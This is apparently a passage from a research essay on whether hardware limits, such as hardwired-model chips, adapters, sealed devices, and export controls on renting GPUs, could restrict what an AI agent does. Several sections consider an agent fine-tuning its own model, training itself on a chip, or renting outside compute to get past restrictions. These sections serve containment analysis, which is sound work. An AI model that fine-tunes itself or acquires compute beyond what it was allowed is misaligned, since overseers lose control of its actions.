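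An allow-list looks more promising than a ban. Chips would run only code that an authority had approved, such as the code for running one named model on one type of server. Scher and Thiergart rate this as medium, with two to five years of development. It avoids having to recognise every form of training, but it removes most of the flexibility that makes chips like Jalapeño useful, and the authority would have to approve every new model.

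### Small models and frontier models

A chip that can train a small model may be too slow to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Kumaresan reports a measured peak of 19 trillion operations per second for the M4 Max's Neural Engine. At that rate, training would take about a thousand years without a pause. The limit is only one of speed, but in practice it rules out training such a model on a single laptop.

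The memory and link requirements also become harder to meet. The table scales the figures for OPT-30B up to 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, and assumes a population of about a million for evolution strategies.

| | Memory for one copy of the model | Data that chips exchange for each update |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | About 140 gigabytes | No updates |
| Backpropagation with Adam | About 1.4 terabytes | Gradients of about 140 gigabytes |
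| Evolution strategies | Little more than inference | Scores of about 4 megabytes |

Evolution strategies need little communication because each chip can use the other chips' random seeds to recreate the changes they tested, so the chips only have to share how well each change performed. Restricting the links between chips would therefore affect this method much less than backpropagation. However, nobody has shown that it can train a frontier model from scratch at a reasonable cost, and the integer model that Sarkar and colleagues trained is too weak to settle the question. For now, avoiding backpropagation to save memory and bandwidth requires many more forward passes.

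Large inference systems are also acquiring the memory and links between chips that once distinguished training systems. Scher and Thiergart assumed in 2024 that efficient inference needs dozens or a few hundred well-connected chips, while large training runs need thousands. OpenAI can link up to 2,048 Jalapeño chips in one network, partly to prepare for models with 10 to 20 trillion weights. Shan and colleagues put the revised chip's peak speed at 13.4 quadrillion low-precision operations per second. If 2,048 of them could train at a tenth of that speed, the 70-billion-weight model would take about two and a half days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 14 months, so a developer who wanted to finish sooner would need several such networks and a fast connection between them.

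An agent would not need to train a model from scratch to change its own behaviour. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less computing power, and the eight-GPU experiments in *GRZO* finished within a working day. A chip that is unsuitable for frontier training may still be adequate for fine-tuning. To rule out fine-tuning in hardware, a designer would have to make the weights unchangeable.

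## If one model is built permanently into a chip, what can that chip still do?

The HC1, a chip that Taalas launched in February 2026, has the language model Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. Nobody can rewrite the model's eight billion weights, but the chip's owner can still change the prompt, the context length and a small set of added weights. The owner can also give the chip new tasks, because a language model's behaviour depends on the text it receives as well as on its weights.

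### How the HC1 works

An H100 GPU serving Llama 3.1 8B to one user at one byte per weight would be limited to about 420 tokens per second because it has to read the weights from memory for every token. The HC1 skips this step. Futurum Group's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* explains that the HC1's weights sit in a mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are set when the chip is made. Taalas says a single transistor can both store a four-bit weight and do the multiplication.

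*The path to ubiquitous AI*, by the company's co-founder and chief executive, Bajic, reports 17,000 tokens per second per user, measured with about 1,000 tokens each of input and output. An outside test in CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) found roughly the same speed, 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second on typical questions in the online demo. The demo produced an outline for a 14-chapter book in 0.064 seconds. At the speed Bajic reports, the 20,000 tokens of the earlier bug-fixing task would take just over a second, compared with at least seven minutes for the 70-billion-weight model on an H100.

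The smaller model is also much less likely to fix the bug, and Taalas weakened it further to fit it on the chip. The HC1 stores some weights in six bits and others in three, which can represent only eight values. Bajic acknowledges that this makes the model's answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. Taalas's second-generation chip, the HC2, uses standard four-bit numbers.

Size is a harder problem. According to Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon*, the HC1 covers up to 815 square millimetres, almost as much as an H100, and the largest models have about a hundred times as many weights as it can hold. Taalas's answer is to spread a model over many chips. Wccftech reports 12,000 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips. That figure probably comes from a simulation of later hardware, because R1 has 671 billion weights and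 30 HC1s could hold only 240 billion. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) says the HC2 is meant for models of about 20 billion weights, so 30 of them would hold about 600 billion, nearly enough for R1.

Bajic planned to have a mid-sized reasoning model on HC1 hardware in the company's labs by spring 2026, and to deploy a frontier model on the HC2 in winter. On 6 August, the chip maker AMD announced an agreement to buy the company, Taalas, and said it would develop systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). The announcement did not mention either model. The purchase closed on 17 November, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, up to $1.4 billion of it conditional.

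### What the owner can still change

A finished chip can run only the model it was made for, a limit that HotHardware's *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* describes as "zero flexibility". But the chip still has ordinary rewritable memory. This memory holds the KV cache, and the owner can set how long a context it should cover. The memory can also hold low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of extra weights used to fine-tune a model without changing the original ones.

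An adapter adds a correction to a layer's output. If the layer multiplies its inputs X by a fixed matrix W, the adapted layer computes:

Y = XW + XAB

A is a tall, thin matrix and B is a short, wide one, so their product has the same shape as W, but storing A and B takes far fewer numbers. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, the adapter has 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. Fine-tuning changes only A and B, so W can stay in read-only memory.

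A thin adapter with 16 columns can alter the layer's response along only 16 of 4,096 directions. That is often enough to teach a style or a specialised task, but not to replace everything the model has learned. If A and B were both as large as W, their product could cancel W and replace it with any other matrix. The limit on changing the model is therefore the amount of rewritable memory available for adapters on the chip.

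The HC1 shows that unchangeable weights rule out fine-tuning only if the maker also leaves out support for adapters. An agent with permission to load adapters could even use the chip for its own training. Sarkar and colleagues' evolution strategies would suit the chip because they test random changes that already have the form of an adapter, and a chip that generates 17,000 tokens per second could test them quickly. The result would depend on how large an adapter the chip accepts and how fast the host can swap adapters, but Bajic specifies neither.

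Replacing the whole model requires a new chip. Taalas says making one takes two months from receiving a model, and CBINEWS reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change. Two months is short for chip manufacturing, but an agent can't replace the chip alone, since it would need a factory's cooperation and a person to install the new one.

### Can a fixed model run any program?

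Once its adapters are set, a hardwired chip always computes the same function, which turns the tokens in its context into scores for the next token. A CPU's circuits are also fixed, yet it can run any program that fits in memory. Researchers have asked whether a language model can do the same, with the prompt as its program.

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) explains that a model by itself is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, if it always picks the highest-scoring token and can read only a limited number of tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a context of 4,096, the number of possible contexts has about 21,000 digits but is still finite, so the model cannot handle inputs of every length. A laptop is also a finite automaton by this standard, but unlike a model with a short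 context, it can hold a large codebase.

Schuurmans then gave a model an external memory, a table that stores pieces of text under names. A short program ran this cycle:

1. It fetched the prompt stored under the name "op", which served as the current instruction.
2. It filled in any values that the prompt referred to, such as the symbol at the current position on a tape.
3. It sent the prompt to the model.
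4. It searched the model's answer for assignments, such as a new value for a tape cell or a new "op", and stored them.
5. It repeated the cycle until "op" contained the word "halt".

The tape belonged to a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine. This one has only 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, if it reads a 0, it leaves the 0 in place, moves right and switches to state B. If it reads a 1, it moves right and stays in state A. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state, so the model only had to choose between two results based on the symbol on the tape.

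There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 on Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, without changing its weights, and the model answered every one correctly. Since every step of any computation on this machine is one of the 29 cases, checking them was enough to prove that the system could run any program, given unlimited memory.

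The result was fragile. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to "if, then, otherwise" instructions, so every prompt used a plain "if, then". A year later, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) raised a more serious objection in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They wrote that the external program weakened the result because it did part of the computation. The program looked up tape cells, kept track of the position and interpreted the model's answers.

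### Text as memory

The later proofs remove most of that outside help. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses the text as the memory. The model reads the beginning of a long string, its answer goes on the end, and the reading position moves forward by one symbol.

This procedure closely resembles a Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, it finds the rule that matches the string's first two symbols, adds the symbols given by that rule to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. For example, suppose the rules add a 1 if the first symbol is 0 and a 0 if it is 1, whatever the second symbol is. The string 011 then becomes 111, then 110, then 100, so three steps flip every bit.

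The string works like a tape joined into a loop. Every symbol eventually comes round to the front, where a rule can copy it or replace it. Schuurmans and colleagues showed how such a system can move backwards as well as forwards through its memory, as a Turing machine does. The 2026 proof then goes as follows:

1. The researchers translate the 15-state universal Turing machine into a Lag system. It has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, of which 1,843 add one symbol and 14 add two. The 14 longer rules let the string grow.
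2. They represent each symbol by a pair of tokens that the language model can read and write, and choose another pair to mark the end of an answer.
3. They put the whole list of rules into a system prompt, a fixed text that comes before every input. An automated search revised the prompt by trial and error, using the rules that the model had got wrong.
4. They give Llama 4, an openly available model from Meta, each of the 1,857 possible pairs, always taking its highest-scoring token.
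5. The model answers all of them correctly. Each step of a longer computation uses one of these rules, so the model can carry out any number of steps without an error.

An earlier version of the proof used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2,027 rules. Google has since withdrawn that model, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Lewandowski and colleagues chose Llama 4 because anyone can download its weights and check the result.

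Lewandowski and colleagues also got the same result from untrained models. They gave three kinds of small network random weights and kept those weights fixed. A random network can't follow a written prompt, so they trained two other networks to find a code that represents each symbol as a list of numbers. With the right code, the random network's output for every pair translated back into the symbols that the rules required. Above a certain size, this worked for all 30 random starting points of each kind of network. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program, because people can give it instructions in ordinary language, but is not what makes it capable of general computation.

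### What the proofs leave out

In both experiments, the researchers supplied the program. Llama 4 had all 1,857 rules in its prompt and had to find the right one. The random networks had no prompt, but the codes for their symbols had room for the same information. At the network size where every run succeeded, each symbol's code had 64 numbers, or about 16,000 for all 249 symbols, and training adjusted them until the network gave the right answer for every rule. The random network still had to combine two symbols into one answer, but it is misleading to say that a universal computer was already hidden inside it.

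The proofs also need a program outside the model to store the full string, send the model the next pair from the front, remove the end marker from the answer, and add the rest to the back. Ordinary text generation instead drops the oldest tokens when the context fills. The program is very simple, but without it a hardwired chip is still a finite automaton. The storage also has to grow. If every rule added only one symbol, the string could never get longer, and the system would be a weaker type of machine, limited to the space its input takes up. As with the accidental general computers described earlier, the generality comes from combining a fixed rule table with a loop and a memory.

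No one has shown the result for the HC1 itself, either. Llama 4 is much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, and Schuurmans found in 2023 that success varied between models. The code for the random networks would not work on the HC1 without changes, because it feeds them lists of numbers and the HC1 takes tokens. An adapter trained on the 1,857 rules might work, because looking up a pair in a list is simple.

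Even on a very fast chip, running programs this way would be hopelessly slow. Each model call has to produce at least four tokens, which encode one symbol and the end marker. At 17,000 tokens per second, that allows at most 4,250 calls per second. One step of the simulated Turing machine can require cycling through the whole string, with one call per symbol. Such a step would take about a quarter of a second for a string of 1,000 symbols and about four minutes for a million symbols. The 2023 design is faster because it can access any tape cell directly, so a step needs only one call, but the outside program does more of the computation.

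### Running an algorithm and inventing one

Other researchers have reported that language models can't plan or reason reliably, often citing simple tests that the models fail. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude from their proof that such failures cannot come from an inherent computational limit, since a suitable prompt exists for anything a computer can do. They are right in principle, if the model can use as many steps and as much memory as it needs. A model that has to answer within a few thousand tokens may still face a real limit.

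But the suitable prompt may have to contain the solution. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B cannot find a difficult bug but a 70-billion-weight model can. If the small model can execute the 1,857 rules, a prompt that encodes the larger model and its weights would make it find the bug. Somebody would have to train the larger model first, and the small model would only carry out the mechanical steps of simulating it.

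The simulation would also be too slow to be useful. The larger model needs about 140 billion operations per token. Even if each of the chip's 4,250 calls per second performed one operation, a single token would take about a year. The real time would be far longer, because the string would have to hold 70 billion weights and pass through the chip repeatedly.

The experiment with random networks is the best evidence that executing algorithms and devising them are different abilities. A random network can in principle run any program, but its ordinary output is gibberish. It cannot suggest a program, notice a mistake or decide what to try next. Those abilities come from training, so a hardwired chip has them only to the extent that the model built into it does. An agent can also easily get general computation elsewhere. For example, if it needs to run a sorting algorithm, it can write a few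 lines of code and have its host execute them.

### What a hardwired chip does limit

The most important limit on an agent that runs on such a chip is the quality of the built-in model, which falls behind as new models appear. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* notes that a leading model can be out of date within six months, while the chip remains tied to it.

Speed can make up for some of this. Suppose the small model has a 2% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, and each attempt takes 2,000 tokens. An HC1 could generate 100 attempts in about 12 seconds. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 87% of the time, and the agent could use the project's tests to find it. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller. The method fails when the agent has no reliable way to check its answers, or when the model's chance of solving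 the problem is close to zero.

The chip's rewritable memory limits its context length. At one byte per value, Llama 3.1 8B needs about 64 kilobytes of KV cache per token. Bajic does not give the chip's maximum context, but 230 megabytes, the amount of memory on Groq's first chip, would hold about 3,500 tokens. An agent's history of 128,000 tokens would need more than 8 gigabytes. The harness can work around a short context by summarising old steps, or by searching a store of documents and inserting only the relevant passages. ITdaily points out that this search can run as ordinary software around the chip. The agent can then work through a large codebase, but it sees only a small part at a time, so it will tend to miss connections between distant files.

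The fixed weights protect the model from tampering but also prevent repairs. An agent cannot rewrite the model it runs on, apart from any adapter it can load. If certain prompts turn out to make the model behave dangerously, the maker can't correct the main weights either. The maker has to add an adapter, filter the inputs and outputs with other software, or replace the chip.

None of this restricts the agent to a particular task. The same HC1 can explain why the sky is blue, outline a book, or write a command for a harness to run, depending on its prompt. A maker that wanted to restrict the tasks would have to build in a narrower model. For instance, a chip with only a handwritten-digit recogniser built in could not write code, whatever its input, because it could output only ten scores, one for each digit.

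## What can an agent hand over to other processors and other machines?

An agent on a narrow chip can do most of what other agents can do, as long as it can pass work to other processors. The chip only has to run the model, which only has to write a usable request. The machine's own CPU, a rented server or another company's model can do the rest. The slowdown depends on which parts of the task run on slow hardware and how much data has to move.

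### One tool call

Suppose someone asks an agent for the 10,000th prime number, and the agent's model runs on a chip that can do nothing else.

1. The harness sends the question to the model, and the accelerator generates a request to run a short Python program, which tests one whole number after another until it has found 10,000 primes.
2. The harness checks that the agent may run code and starts Python on the CPU.
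3. The CPU does a few million divisions. After each one, it either tries another divisor or moves on to the next number. Finally it prints 104729.
4. The harness adds these six characters to the prompt, and the accelerator runs the model again to write the reply.

The open-ended loop ran on the CPU, so it did not matter that the accelerator could not run one (Apple's Neural Engine, for example, cannot). The CPU runs this program in a fraction of a second. The HC1 can simulate at most 4,250 steps per second, so the same divisions would take it over ten minutes, even if each took only one step.

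In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of controlling an agent. In some systems, the model decides whether to call a tool or finish. In others, Python code calls the tools and the model in an order that a programmer chose beforehand. The CPU runs the code that starts each step, even when the model makes the decision.

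Tools can also make up for a weak model. Raj and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could outperform GPT-3, which has 175 billion, when GPT-J had tools such as a calculator. A chip that can run only a small model may therefore limit an agent less than the model's size suggests, at least on tasks where a suitable tool exists.

### How the work divides between the model and its tools

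Raj and colleagues timed five agents on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other had a 72-core Nvidia CPU and a faster H200 GPU. The table shows the share of each task's time spent on work outside the model.

| Task | Work outside the model | With the RTX Pro 6000 | With the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from 115 gigabytes of documents | Searching the documents | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
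| Chemistry with large molecules | Calculating the molecules' shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from web pages | Summarising the pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Writing and running programs | Running the code | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| Solving mathematics problems | Mostly calls to an online calculator | About 12% | About 23% |

The tools usually took a larger share of the running time on the machine with the faster GPU, because the model finished sooner while the tools took about as long. But the machines also had different CPUs, so the GPU may not account for the whole difference.

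Other measurements vary just as widely. *AgentCgroup* (2026) recorded 144 tasks and found that the model took 40–45% of the time, tools took 13–24%, and starting the agent and its isolated workspace took most of the rest. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* found that the model took most of the time across its workloads, though tools took a noticeable share in two of them.

These results do not necessarily conflict, because the division of time depends on the task as well as the agent. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, ran Claude Code on six categories of request. The model took up to 90% of the time in some categories, while tools took up to 84% in others. In five of ten applications, work outside the model took at least as much time as the model. One of these agents operated a desktop computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and the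 simulated desktop took over 70% of its time.

Some tool time is also spent on work that doesn't run on a CPU. One agent that did machine-learning research spent 90% of its time running experiments that used GPUs. In *AgentCgroup*, one of the two models spent 17% of its tool time waiting for sub-agents, which are copies of an agent that work on part of a task. A chip that only ran the main model would leave all of this work to other hardware.

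Power measurements show the hand-over more directly. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a server's power use while an agent fixed software bugs. The two GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model generated text. While the tools ran, GPU use fell almost to zero and the GPUs drew about 150 watts. The CPUs stayed active during the tool calls and accounted for nearly a quarter of the server's total power.

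Some jobs therefore need a substantial computer as the host. Chang and colleagues found that an agent's workspace typically needed at most 0.8 gigabytes of memory, but one needed 28 gigabytes while compiling and testing code. Several agents can share a host because, as *AgentLens* (2026) found, their demand for the CPU comes in short bursts. Sharing caused a modest slowdown in one of Chang and colleagues' tests. An installation job took 66 seconds when eight agents' workspaces shared 128 CPUs, compared with 54 seconds when each workspace had 16 CPUs to itself.

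### When only part of the work slows down

Moving one part of a task to slow hardware does not slow down the other parts. Let *p* be the share of the original time that this part took, and let *s* be the number of times slower it becomes. If the original task took one unit of time, then:

new time = (1 − *p*) + *p* · *s*

For example, if half of the work becomes 5 times slower, the whole task takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 times as long. If only a tenth of the work becomes 100 times slower, the task takes 0.9 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 times as long. A 2.8-hour task would then take about 30 hours, compared with 11.6 days if all of the work were 100 times slower.

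The same loss of hardware can therefore affect two agents very differently. If the machine with the H200 lost its GPU and the model ran 20 times slower on the CPU, the document task would take about 3 times as long, because searching took up to 89% of the time, leaving 11% for the model. The mathematics task would take almost 16 times as long, because the model took 77% of the time.

The formula also applies to speedups, where *s* is less than 1. Even an infinitely fast model could not reduce the time below 1 − *p*. In the programming task, where running code took up to 65% of the time, a chip like the HC1 could save only about 35%. Computer scientists call this version Amdahl's law.

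People are often the slowest part of the process. Chang and colleagues examined one day's records of 35,037 sessions with a coding agent and found that the model and tools were active for 20% of the typical session. The rest was mostly waiting, for instance for a person to approve an action or give a new instruction. If people took as long as before, making the computing 5 times slower would lengthen such a session by only 80%.

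The formula assumes that the parts of a task run one after another and that the slower hardware can do the work at all. If a test suite needs 28 gigabytes of memory and the host has 4, the host can't run it, so no value of *s* applies. The agent has to find another machine or skip the tests.

### When sending work elsewhere pays

Sending a job to another machine saves time if:

local time > network delay + data ÷ bandwidth + remote time

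The network delay is the time even a very short message takes to reach the other machine and come back. The data include both the request and the result. The remote time includes any wait for the other machine to become free.

Running a language model is well suited to remote hardware because it requires a lot of computation but little data transfer. A task history of 128,000 tokens is about half a megabyte of text, which takes 0.04 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. With a network delay of 0.05 seconds per call, 200 calls of this size add about 18 seconds to a task. In the earlier bug-fixing example, generating the text took almost twelve hours on slow hardware and seven minutes on an H100.

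Searching a large collection of documents is the opposite case. Raj and colleagues' 115 gigabytes would take more than two and a half hours to send over the same connection. It makes more sense to send the few dozen bytes of the question to a machine that already has the documents.

Splitting a model in half across two machines can also be a poor choice, even though little data moves, because the machines have to exchange messages for every token. A delay of 0.05 seconds per token would add about 17 minutes to the seven minutes it takes to generate 20,000 tokens. Large models can run across many chips inside a data centre because the links there have much shorter delays. Delay and bandwidth also affect training spread over many sites.

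Chang and colleagues measured how separating the parts of an agent affects its speed. Their test system answered questions with a language model, a database, and a smaller model that turned text into lists of numbers for searching. Moving data between the three took negligible time when they were on one machine, but when they were on separate machines and ten requests arrived at once, the network became congested and transfers took 67.5% of the time. Keeping together the parts that exchange the most data made the system up to 4.5 times faster.

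An agent's operator can avoid much of this delay with a sensible layout, so a slow network limits an agent less than having no network does. The agents that Chang and colleagues tested moved at most tens of megabytes over the whole session. Forty megabytes take about three seconds to transfer at 100 megabits per second, while many of the coding tasks took over ten minutes.

### Rented computers and other models

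An agent can use a rented server the same way it uses its own host. It sends a command over the network and gets text or files back. This requires a connection, an account, a way to pay, and a harness that allows the call. None of these depends on the chip that runs the model.

The other machine may also run an AI model. Chang and colleagues tested HuggingGPT, in which a language model hands work on images and other media to specialised models. They also tested a research agent that used one model for planning and others for writing and summarising. Its developers could change the writing and summarising models without changing the planning model. The test workload took 10 hours with a faster model in both roles and 14 hours with a slower, more capable one.

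Agents often delegate work from a strong model to a weaker one to save money. *Scepsy* (2026) describes a coding agent whose main model gives parts of the work to sub-agents that run on a smaller model. Over 62 requests, the main model typically accounted for 95% of the two models' combined running time, so the hand-over was useful but minor.

A weak model can also call a stronger one. If an agent on an HC1 cannot fix a bug, it can send the code and the error message to a frontier model, receive a corrected file, and run the tests on its host. The built-in model still has to detect when it needs help, include the relevant files, and put the answer in the right place. These tasks are much easier than finding the bug, so in such cases the best model the agent can call matters more than the one in its chip.

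An agent that depends on a stronger remote model gives control to whoever runs that model. The provider can refuse a request, record it, or close the account. This makes the agent easier to stop than one with a capable model on its own hardware, unless it can simply switch to another provider.

### Owning a chip and using one

Restricting who can own a chip does not necessarily restrict who can use it, as US export controls show. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. But according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, the government decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Renting out remote access to a chip was therefore legal in places where selling the chip required a licence.

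TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed International and similar firms built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. Chinese engineers could run their programs on chips that never entered China.

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 brings the protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments, according to the Commerce Department bureau that issued it (BIS, 2026). Its main requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that exporters get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau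 or other countries under a US arms embargo.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't stay below the limit by splitting its chips among several buildings.

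The rule still relies on control over the supply of chips. A data centre that already provides this much computing power to such customers has 90 days to get a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions". The government can influence how people use chips in another country because the chips' owner will probably want to buy more. It would have less influence over an owner who already had enough.

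People also get around restrictions on ownership. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Controls on renting may be easier to enforce in one respect, since a data centre can cut off a customer immediately, while a smuggled chip is hard to retrieve. But the data centre first has to know who the customer is.

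The rule applies to companies and large amounts of computing power, so it would hardly affect a single agent. An agent that rented eight GPUs, enough for the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, would use about 1% of the threshold. Running the agent's model on a narrow chip would not stop the agent from renting other chips. Preventing that mostly means controlling its network connection, passwords and money.

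### A device with nowhere to send its work

A sealed device, with no general-purpose host and no network, would be much more restrictive. It might consist of a keypad, a small screen, a battery and a chip with one model built in. The user would type a question and read the answer.

Some circuit still has to do the host's basic jobs, which are to turn the typed text into tokens, feed each new token back to the model, and stop at an end marker or after a maximum number of tokens. A designer could build a fixed circuit for this. A small ordinary processor with its program in read-only memory would be cheaper, but it would bring back the kind of weakness that attackers exploited in the JBIG2 image format. If a bug let the typed text overwrite the processor's working memory, an attacker might be able to use the processor as a general-purpose computer.

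The designer would also have to leave out any way to load adapters, any port for testing or reprogramming, and any radio. The device's rewritable memory should hold only the current conversation and clear itself afterwards, so that the model cannot save information for later conversations.

Even this device could do a little general computation, because the model can read its own output. With the four-token encoding from the earlier proof, a context of 4,096 tokens would have room for about a thousand simple steps. That might be enough to add some long numbers, but not to run a test suite.

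Leaving out the network hardware is safer than switching it off, because isolation that depends on settings can fail through a simple mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly offline tests to the internet. A device with no network circuits can't be misconfigured in this way, though someone could still open it and add some.

The device would then lose most of what makes agents useful. It could suggest a correction to a bug but could not test it, look up the current version of a library or search a large codebase. By step 261 of a real coding session that Chang and colleagues examined, the model was reading 166,721 tokens to write 151. The KV cache of Llama 3.1 8B would take up about 11 gigabytes for a context that long, at one byte per value.

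A sealed device makes more sense when the job is narrow and the designers know it in advance. A pocket translator doesn't need a command line, and a machine that reads the numbers on envelopes only has to output digits. Leaving out the host and the network does little to limit devices like these.

Strictly speaking, the device would contain a model rather than an agent, since it has no tools. But a user can do the host's job by copying a program from the screen, running it on a laptop and typing in the result. At one minute per step, 261 steps would take over four hours. The slow pace gives the user a chance to refuse each step, but this is a safeguard only if the user understands the code.

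The device's circuits cannot control what happens to an answer after someone reads it. If the model can explain how to break into a computer, a reader can follow the explanation. A maker can reduce this risk by restricting the output, for example to "accept" or "reject", but even a single word can have large effects if a bank uses it to approve loans automatically. A user could also automate the copying by pointing a camera at the screen and connecting a laptop to the keypad. The laptop could then run the model's programs and type in the results, so the model would have a host again without anyone opening the device.

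## Does specialised hardware steer which kinds of AI get built?

An agent on a narrow chip can send work to other machines, but researchers deciding what kind of model to develop can mostly afford to test only models that run well on the chips they can buy. Specialised hardware has probably steered AI towards large neural networks in this way, and then towards one design, the transformer. This happened largely by accident and would be hard to do on purpose, especially now that AI systems can write fast code for unfamiliar chips.

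### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. A good idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure until the right tools exist.

Hooker's oldest case is the analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. Babbage never built it, partly because its parts were hard to make precisely enough. The design included memory and conditional branching, two features of a general-purpose computer. Engineers rediscovered these ideas about a century later, when electronic parts made them practical.

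Neural networks are the main example of hardware affecting which kinds of AI get built. Researchers had invented backpropagation by the 1960s, reinvented it twice, and used it to train convolutional networks in 1989. Hooker estimates that about three decades passed before most researchers took deep networks seriously, and attributes much of that delay to hardware. CPUs executed instructions one at a time and fetched data through a single channel to memory, which made them slow at multiplying large matrices.

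The solution came from video games. GPUs, originally made for graphics, do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers started training networks on them. Hooker compares a Google paper from 2012, which used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats, with a paper from the next year that did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. (The later paper describes three GPU servers, so Hooker's figure is probably for one of them, but the saving is enormous either way.)

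Programming languages also influenced which kinds of AI got built. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually learned LISP or Prolog. Both languages suit symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge as logical rules, and several special-purpose machines of the 1980s were better suited to them too. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, so most people who worked on them used lower-level languages such as C++.

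*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a later example. For about a decade, the best translation programs relied on huge tables of phrases. In 2013, researchers revived a neural design from 1997 that GPUs had made practical. Neural systems were winning the field's annual competitions within two years, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016.

These cases are good evidence that hardware affected the timing, but they can't separate its effect from those of other changes in the same period, such as the new availability of large collections of labelled images and translated text. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. The history also consists mostly of ideas that eventually succeeded, so it gives little sense of how many neglected ideas were bad.

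The hardware lottery acts on a whole research field. A network would have computed the same function on a 1989 CPU as on a GPU, only more slowly, so for any one program the hardware limits speed. But when experiments are slow, researchers run fewer of them, so the slower approach gets less tuning, fewer tools and less money, and falls further behind. This affects an agent indirectly, because its model probably belongs to the family that the field has worked on most.

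### Why it costs more to leave the common path

Hooker warned that specialised chips make it more expensive to try different approaches to AI. In 2020, a new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it made commercial sense only if people used it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore designed chips for operations they expected to last, above all matrix multiplication.

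Hooker's example of a design held back by hardware is the capsule network, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It has many small groups of units and repeatedly adjusts how much each group's output counts, depending on how well the groups' predictions match. Barham and Isard reported in 2019 that these operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs.

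Hooker gives no figure for the slowdown, but a rough calculation shows how large it could be. Some capsule networks multiply by many separate 4-by-4 matrices. One of these would fill only 16 of the 65,536 cells in the first TPU's grid. A programmer could place 64 of them along the grid's diagonal and fill the remaining cells with zeros, but only 1,024 cells would do useful work, so the chip would run at no more than 1/64 of its peak speed.

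*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that transformers consist largely of big matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. A design that is cheap to train attracts more users, better tools and more investment, and its popularity can then look like proof that it is the best design. The paper adds that this doesn't discredit transformers or show that any alternative is better.

Some chips are designed specifically for transformers. The 2025 survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* lists research designs such as AccelTran, which skips some of a transformer's less important calculations, and HeTraX, which combines different kinds of core to run the whole model. Sohu is a commercial example, and chips with one model built in are even more specialised.

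In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) worries that such chips could sideline approaches that might be better in the long run, such as text diffusion. A text diffusion model starts with a blank or scrambled passage and refines all of it over several passes. Text diffusion is a weak example, because most of these models use a transformer for each pass and process many tokens at once, which suits accelerators. Like Hooker, Yazdanbakhsh does not measure how far hardware alone holds back a promising alternative.

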